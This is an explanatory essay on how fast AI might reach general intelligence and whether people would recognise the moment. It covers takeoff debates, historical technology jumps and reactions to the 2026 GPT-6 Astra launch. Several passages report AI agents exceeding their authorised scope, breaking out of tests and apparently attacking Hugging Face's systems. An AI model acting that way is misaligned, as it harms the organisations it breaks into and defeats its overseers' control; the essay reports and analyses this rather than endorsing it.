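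Byrnes expects a sudden jump because he thinks an AI that learns without imitating people would have no borrowed knowledge to make its early versions useful. A half-finished version might resemble a slow infant and do worse than existing chatbots at everything people wanted from it. He therefore thinks making such an AI relevant at all is only slightly easier than making it superintelligent. He guesses that getting from the first stage to the second would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions. It might also take little computation, so a small group could do it without an enormous data centre.

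Person-years don't translate directly into warning time. Thirty people could do 30 person-years of work in a year, and 300 people might do it in about five weeks if they could divide it perfectly. A small, secretive team would give the public little warning in either case, though its members could still watch the system improve.

Several readers disputed whether a simple core implies quick development. One commented on *Foom & Doom 1* that a 30-page guide could explain much of a modern language model, but researchers needed many years to get there. The brain also seems far more complicated than a language model. The existence of brains shows that efficient general intelligence is possible, but not how many experiments would fail before researchers built it, or how good the failed systems would be.

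A strong objection is that developers wouldn't have to start with a system that knows as little as an infant. Nearly every training method can mix imitation with trial and error, so they could combine the new method with language models. Even a poor version might then improve existing products, and companies would adopt it in stages. The objection would fail only if the new method combined badly with language models, or if its early versions added nothing that a language model lacked.

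The need for experience could also slow a brain-like AI. A program can teach itself chess by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won, but a machine learning medicine has to find out what happens to patients. Byrnes replies that a capable learner could still go within 24 hours from knowing nothing about cryptocurrency to understanding it better than any expert, by reading and experimenting with the code. This is plausible for subjects in which most of the evidence is already on a computer. An AI that learned a hundred times as fast as a child would get through 18 years of learning in about two months, but its speed would not shorten a six-month clinical trial.

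Byrnes's argument is the strongest case for a jump without visible preparation, because steady progress in language models isn't evidence against it. Its weakness is that hardly anything before the discovery could be evidence for it either.

### Progress the public can't use

Capability could also rise steadily inside a company and jump in public. This would happen if the company withheld several models and then released the newest. A constant delay wouldn't cause a jump, because if every model came out six months late, the public would see the same curve, only later. At 16 points a year on Epoch's index, six months of withheld progress amounts to eight points, about half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

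In 2026 such gaps became easier to see. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed to an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from about $150–165 a day in early July to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as Astra. If he is right, they had it for five or six weeks before OpenAI began offering it to selected customers on 3 September. At the usual pace, that is a lead of about two points, which is too small to cause a public shock.

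Other models stayed internal for longer. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. A company can also release a model but restrict one ability. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, so most users can't find out how good it is at hacking.

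Secrecy matters most when a company uses its best model to build the next one. It can do this without releasing the model to customers, and if internal progress speeds up, the gap in capability between its internal and public models grows every month, even if the release delay stays constant. But customers bring in money for chips, which gives the company a reason not to wait too long.

Outsiders would still have some evidence. They can follow orders for chips, data centres' electricity use, and the results that companies choose to publish. Security incidents can also provide evidence. The AI platform Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Independent testers with access before release can learn more, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting outside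 evaluators work inside their companies. The public can't work out a date for AGI from these sources, but together they make several years of progress harder to hide than several weeks of it.

### Christiano's case for continuity

Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, defended a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argues that it's easier to build a worse version of something, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. He concludes that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build one that is merely very powerful, and it will already be changing the world. He thinks this pattern has held very well throughout the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

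Competition supports the argument. If it's worth raising a billion dollars to build an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth raising half a billion six months earlier to build one that could transform it. Christiano answers the argument from feedback similarly, saying that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.

According to AI Impacts, Christiano also proposed calling takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has known. In Bostrom's terms, it would probably be moderate.

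*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple case in which AI and people can replace each other perfectly and AI output triples every year. In the table, human output stays at 100.

| Year | Output of AI | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

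Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Yet AI grows from a tenth of the economy to three-quarters in three years. Modestly faster AI growth would make the takeoff fast. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the economy would double within one year before it had doubled over a four-year period.

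### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, answered the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that any powerful AI will have precursors, but denies that their effects must be nearly as large, and he gives three examples. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers did not have earlier prototypes that flew 80 per cent slower. Nobody launched a currency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and got a tenth of its transactions.

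Yudkowsky's most important example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are very similar, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees can't get even a tenth of the way there. Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for reproduction, not for skill at science. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they should find useful intermediate stages that evolution didn't produce. Yudkowsky answers that adding a fairly small number of genes produced competence in a huge range of new subjects, so a small change in the design of a mind can have that effect, whatever the designer's goal.

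The human example shows that such a leap is possible, but it is only one case, and the process that produced it was very unlike a commercial laboratory. Christiano's explanation makes another leap less likely but doesn't rule it out. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky compares feedback in AI to a nuclear pile. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, and if it is 1.001 times as large, the reaction grows without limit. A tiny improvement at the threshold can therefore change the eventual result, but the speed of growth depends on how long each generation lasts. At 1.001, doubling takes about 693 generations. Neutrons can double very quickly, but at one generation a month it would take about 58 years. The comparison implies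 an explosion in AI capability only if AI is well past the threshold or its cycles of improvement are very short.

Yudkowsky's objection to the test is stronger. Laws and habits limit economic output, as technology does. A machine that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes months. He expects world output to stay on its trend until an AI becomes powerful enough to ignore such limits, and then to leave the trend abruptly, with disastrous results. If he is right, normal economic growth would not be evidence that capability was growing smoothly or that a jump was far away. Output can also jump when capability has not, if looser rules let firms use abilities that AI has had for years.

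Since 2021, AI that falls well short of most definitions of AGI has been useful enough for programmers and freelancers to reorganise their work around it, which favours Christiano's view on this point. But his test requires these weaker systems to double world output in four years, and nothing like that has happened yet.

### How often technologies have jumped

Both sides appeal to history, and AI Impacts tried to count the cases of abrupt technological progress. The group collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly (AI Impacts, 2019). Many came from acquaintances, from questions on Facebook and Quora, and from people responding to the offer of a reward. The researchers found others by searching for images of abrupt graphs. They had not investigated, or had not finished investigating, around 50 of the suggestions.

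The researchers measured a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress. If a record rises by 2 units a year and then suddenly rises by 30 more than expected, the jump is worth 15 years. For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, they compared ratios, so at 10 per cent growth a year, a sudden tripling is worth about 11.5 years. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large, and counted both as "substantial". A substantial jump is "robust" if they also judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. This excludes many jumps that could come from sparse or noisy records.

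AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had a substantial jump and 15 had a large one. The 88 substantial jumps came from 63 events, because one invention can affect several measures. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Some trends jumped repeatedly, such as the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships, which had eleven jumps, and their displacement, which had six.

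AI Impacts (2015) looked for trends that might contain large jumps, so it calls the result a "loose upper bound" on how common such jumps are in similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* quotes its figure that 32 per cent of the trends had at least one large and robust jump. The post also reports a separate count in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" discontinuity. If a third of these met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post supposes, the share would be 8 per cent.

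Even the 8 per cent figure covers a jump at any time in a technology's recorded history, but AGI would arrive suddenly only if the jump came close to the human level. As an illustration, if a typical trend covers 200 years and a jump is equally likely in every decade, a 32 per cent chance over the whole period means about 2 per cent per decade, and an 8 per cent chance means about 0.4 per cent. These figures may be too low for AI, which improves so quickly that a decade of work on it may contain as many inventions as a century of shipbuilding.

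Measuring jumps in years of progress also sets a high bar for AI. At 16 points a year, ten years of progress on Epoch's index is 160 points, more than nine times the distance from GPT-5 to Astra. A two-year leap would be extraordinary for anyone who uses AI, and might take a system from below most definitions of AGI to above them, but AI Impacts wouldn't count it as substantial. The historical record is therefore good evidence against assuming that AI will leap a decade ahead overnight, but much weaker evidence against a jump of a year or two.

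## Whether people would recognise the moment

Even a jump in capability would cause an "oh shit" moment only if a great many people recognised it at about the same time.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known argument that people won't recognise the moment in time for it to be useful. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had acted independently, with the same 75 per cent chance of responding, fewer than 2 per cent of such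 groups would be expected to do nothing.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so people try to appear calm while they check how others react, and they see only other people appearing calm. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. It creates common knowledge, meaning everyone knows about the alarm and knows that everyone else knows, so people can leave the building without looking foolish.

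He expects many signs of AGI but no moment when everyone recognises it, because people will always be able to dispute the signs. The first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people learned that computers had improved, but also that a machine could play superb chess with methods of little use for anything else. Sceptics can argue that the next success also relies on such narrow methods, and they may be right.

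Experts are also bad at seeing what is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky thinks that researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard it would be to build with their present tools, and that it will feel hard until somebody knows how to do it. At one conference he asked a panel, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One chose a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other chose a score of 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, where the best recent result was 50 to 60 per cent. A paper that appeared within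 about six weeks of the conference reported results of up to 70 per cent.

Yudkowsky picked Wright and Fermi as examples because their predictions were wrong, and he accepts that people also said "decades" when flight really was decades away. The examples show that "not for fifty years" is weak evidence about timing, but not that AGI is near.

Yudkowsky expects no alarm for AGI "that is not an actual running AGI", and he thinks there is a significant chance that outsiders will see few signs before some equivalent of Hiroshima. His view is compatible with an "oh shit" moment, but it would come only once AGI existed, too late for anyone who had waited for a signal before preparing.

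In the essay, Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still point out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots now hold sensible conversations every day, and OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, yet experts still don't agree that AGI is near. This supports his claim that people would keep disagreeing about the signs. But he also wrote as though an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI, and a later reader asked whether ChatGPT therefore counted. Most of the researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 didn't think AGI existed, although chatbots had improved greatly by then.

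Another reader objected that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If so, institutions could choose a milestone in advance and practise their response to it. AI companies already do something similar for particular dangers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy, and that OpenAI gave only certain partners its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI could do this without anyone agreeing on whether Astra was an AGI. However, OpenAI writes the policy and decides for itself when a model has reached a threshold. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) adds that the company has been rewriting the policy since the attack on Hugging Face in July. A threshold that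 one company controls can't give the public the assurance that a fire alarm gives.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Other sceptics also expect no clear signal, because they think no single event will mark AGI's arrival. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project knew when it had succeeded, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and the bomb's use affected the war almost immediately. In their view, no single level of AI ability is especially significant, so there is no threshold that people could see a system cross. They also expect economic effects to take time, because firms first need useful products, trained staff, new ways of organising work and suitable laws, which took decades for electricity and computers. A company's announcement that it has built AGI would therefore, on this view, give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

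These sceptics agree with Yudkowsky that people will get no clear sign that AGI is close, but they think this is less dangerous than he does. Yudkowsky thinks AGI could destroy all life on Earth, so people who wait for certainty may prepare too late. The sceptics distinguish what a system can do from the power it has, which depends on what people connect it to and let it do. They therefore reject the idea of a point after which humans can no longer stay in control, and they expect society to have time to adapt.

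The point about slow adoption is convincing for economic benefits, since a hospital gains nothing from a system it hasn't bought. It is less convincing for harm, because Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break into its systems. Slow adoption also doesn't rule out sudden recognition. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was news around the world even though it had almost no effect on employment.

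### The declarations of September 2026

When GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September 2026, influential people said that AGI had arrived, beginning with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said that OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". At the launch briefing, according to Forlini, he said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had predicted.

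His other remarks at the briefing were more ambiguous. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." The Next Web, relaying the Washington Post, quotes him as saying "I think we're there." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. So The Next Web's headline reported Brockman as saying that AGI had arrived, while Axios wrote that Astra could eventually be seen as its arrival. Both summaries are fair, but neither describes an announcement clear enough to serve as an alarm.

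The declaration also committed OpenAI to very little. Fortune (2025) describes a clause in the company's agreement with Microsoft that would have restricted Microsoft's access to future technology if the board of OpenAI's nonprofit declared AGI. By September 2026, declaring AGI no longer had any effect under the contract. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said shortly before the launch that declaring AGI would have no significance. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, he calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it is "sort of" here or at least close. A declaration could still be useful to the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Because the declaration could benefit OpenAI and committed it to so little, it is weak evidence that AGI had arrived, even if it was sincere.

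Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less cautious. On 6 September he posted that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI (quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*). The post had more than ten million views by the next morning, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Nvidia made the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, so Huang had a commercial interest. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations of AGI by Huang. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that test in September. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's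 chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

ARC Prize had better evidence than either executive but made no such claim. On ARC-AGI-3, where Astra came close to a perfect score with one of the two harnesses, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes Astra as a noticeable "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's environments have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize had said when it released the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so its caution can't fairly be called moving the goalposts. It also means that no score on this test could have settled the argument.

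Other experts objected for several reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This resembles Chollet's rule, and anyone with access to Astra could test it. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said Astra couldn't be judged an AGI because the term has no stable definition. That is also a reason not to say confidently that Astra falls short. Ben Goertzel, who had been using the model, told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. Forrester, by contrast, accused independent critics of shifting the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

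The dispute continued over the next two months. Researchers disagreed in the October poll, and in November Astra failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

This episode was a good test of whether a declaration can create common knowledge, and the declaration failed to do so. We can't infer much from it about whether people would recognise a much more capable system, because Astra is close to the level at which definitions of AGI give different answers. A well-informed person could reasonably say that it is AGI or that it isn't. That would be much harder to dispute for a machine that could run a company, design a vaccine and learn any new job in a week.

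### A destination that grows vague on approach

Geoffrey Irving, an AI-safety researcher, compares the pursuit of AGI with driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The destination is clear from far away but becomes vague up close. A driver leaving New York only needs to head west. As she gets close, she has to know whether she is going to San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose, and two passengers who agreed about the route for 2,900 miles may disagree about whether they have arrived.

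The idea of AGI was clear when every machine fell far short of every definition of it. In 2005 it made little practical difference whether AGI had to match a median adult or the best specialist, because no program came close to either. The difference matters now that some systems meet one standard and fail another. *Ord Clouds*, a newsletter essay, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. The cloud has a distinct edge from below, but a climber going up notices only a haze that gradually thickens.

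*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* argues that people disagree so much about whether AGI has arrived because it is very close. It compares AGI to a holiday in New York, which everyone understands until they are close enough to ask which borough, theatre and seats. The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can also argue more when more depends on the answer. Definitions of AGI already differed in the early 2000s, but few people cared until companies began to spend billions of dollars on it. The argument about whether AGI has arrived is not new either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that it had, and the four academics who made a similar claim in *Nature* did so seven months before Astra.

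Irving's comparison explains why people disagree as AI approaches AGI, but not how long they will disagree. As with the system that drafts contracts, that depends on how far apart their standards are and how quickly AI improves. At the recent pace of 16 points a year on Epoch's index, people could argue for three years if the easiest and hardest reasonable definitions of AGI were 48 points apart, but for only six months if they were 8 points apart. A sudden moment of recognition is therefore most plausible if AI moves from meeting the easiest definition to meeting the hardest very quickly.

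### Personal recognition in the winter of 2025–26

Opinion can change much faster than capability. For example, Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer agents, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared their effect on the profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

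According to Wiblin, tens of thousands of programmers reacted similarly that December, mostly after using Claude Opus 4.5. They posted games and apps that the model had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. Yet Wiblin knows of no progress in those months on the abilities that sceptics had said were missing, such as learning on the job. He attributes the reaction to more data and computation, which had made the model less likely to fail at each step of a long task. Eventually, giving the model a well-specified task became faster than doing it oneself.

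This is the threshold effect from the hundred-step calculation, except that many people passed the threshold at almost the same time. Tractors became worth buying in different years on different farms, but a new AI model reaches programmers everywhere on the same day. Many of them also do similar work, so their individual moments of surprise can come within a few weeks of each other.

People also influence one another, which can make the change even faster. Sociologists have used models of this kind of influence since the 1970s. Suppose that 100 programmers all privately think the new agents are good, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have. The first will speak without waiting for anyone, the second after one colleague has spoken, the third after two, and so on. Once the first speaks, all the others follow. But if the second programmer needs two colleagues instead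 of one, only the first speaks. The programmers' private opinion of the agents is the same in both cases, so a sudden change in what people say may be weak evidence of how much the machines have improved.

Such swings can also go the other way. Wiblin says GPT-5 was on the existing trend in capability when it came out in August 2025, but the public saw it as a massive flop. He thinks the mood about AI has gone up and down since 2021 somewhat independently of the technology. The December change affected spending as well as mood. The cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by 50 per cent between December and early July, although newer chips were available. Wiblin thinks the likely explanation is that AI was becoming useful faster than manufacturers could supply chips.

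The programmers had found that a machine could do much of their work, which is close to the experience andrehacker asked Hacker News readers to describe. This is good evidence that thousands of people can have that experience within a month, but it doesn't show that they thought AI matched humans at everything. A programmer may be astonished by a coding agent and still not trust it to look after a child or negotiate with a landlord.

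### Professional recognition

Professional recognition would mean that most people who study or build AI agreed it had reached human level. The Cybernews poll is the most direct evidence, and it found no such agreement, but the poll was small and online, so it may not represent the field.

Forecasts changed much less than programmers' opinions did over the winter. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, though perhaps mostly because time had passed. If forecasters had been as shaken as Karpathy, the median would probably have moved clearly earlier. They may have had less reason to be shaken, because a forecaster who already expected good coding agents in 2026 would have learned little from their arrival. The latest published survey answers from AI researchers are from December 2024, so they can't show whether researchers' views changed that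 winter.

People inside AI companies seem to be more alarmed. Wiblin lists a statement, "Pacing the frontier", in which more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies call for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. A public list of names works partly like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, because it shows each worried employee that many colleagues are worried too. But an employee who is concerned about the pace could sign while believing that AGI is years away.

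Yudkowsky expected the fear of looking foolish to keep people quiet. In parts of the AI industry, social pressure may now encourage announcements instead, since executives gain attention by telling reporters that AGI has arrived. This creates a different obstacle to common knowledge. If people hear such claims every few months from someone with something to sell, they have good reason to ignore the next one, even if it is true.

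### Public recognition

The public's largest shock so far was probably ChatGPT, and its timing didn't closely follow advances in the technology. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and that it was obvious to OpenAI's staff from their first conversations with the model that it would change the world. The public met the weaker GPT-3.5 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and got GPT-4 the following March. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test GPT-3.5, and Brockman did not expect the public to love it. The public was astonished months after insiders were, and its reaction depended on when it got a free and simple way to try a model. Brockman was recalling this almost four years later, and he may remember the staff's foresight as clearer than it was.

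The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems, gave the public a different kind of shock. Axios reported in September that worries about the pace of AI had grown louder since July. That was a reporter's judgement rather than a poll, so it doesn't show how many people were worried. The worry was mainly about control. A company's admission that its agents attacked another firm comes closer to a fire alarm than a benchmark score does, because the event is public and hard to dispute. It shows that the agents are dangerous at one kind of work, but not that they match humans across the board. The practical response was limited. According to Forlini, OpenAI added safeguards and delayed Astra, but still launched it about seven weeks after the attack.

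Businesses have adopted AI steadily. The share of US firms using it rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month, according to Census Bureau figures discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). During the same period, programmers talked of an earthquake. At that rate of adoption, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031, though new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

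The figure counts firms, so a bakery that uses AI to write its menu counts as much as a bank that has rebuilt its software department around agents. It misses any increase in how much each firm uses AI. Individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms. Brockman, who has an interest in a large number, guesses that about a third of Americans use ChatGPT every week. Neither figure directly measures whether people think AI has reached the human level, because someone may believe it has and have no use for it at work, or use it every day and think it's stupid.

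Financial markets are another place to look for a sudden change of mind, because investors can act on a new belief within minutes. Shares in Nvidia fell by 2 per cent on the first day of trading after Huang's post, while the computing company CoreWeave, which depends more on OpenAI, rose by 15 per cent. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide because they reflect too many things, such as how fiercely AI companies will compete. He prefers real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer, they have less reason to save, and firms want to borrow more to invest, so real rates should rise. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates.

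By that rule, if investors suddenly expected growth of 10 per cent a year, real rates would rise to about 10 per cent, which would be impossible to miss. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021. Halperin attributes some of this to spending on data centres, but he sees little additional effect from Astra. In a survey he helped run, most groups, from ordinary people to AI researchers, expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to economic growth.

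The interest-rate test detects a belief in rapid growth, which isn't quite the same as a belief in AGI. Investors who thought AGI had arrived but would take decades to spread through the economy would have little reason to expect high rates soon. Halperin also cites work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. He reads this as a sign that the new models disappointed investors. Yields could also have fallen because the releases frightened investors into buying government bonds.
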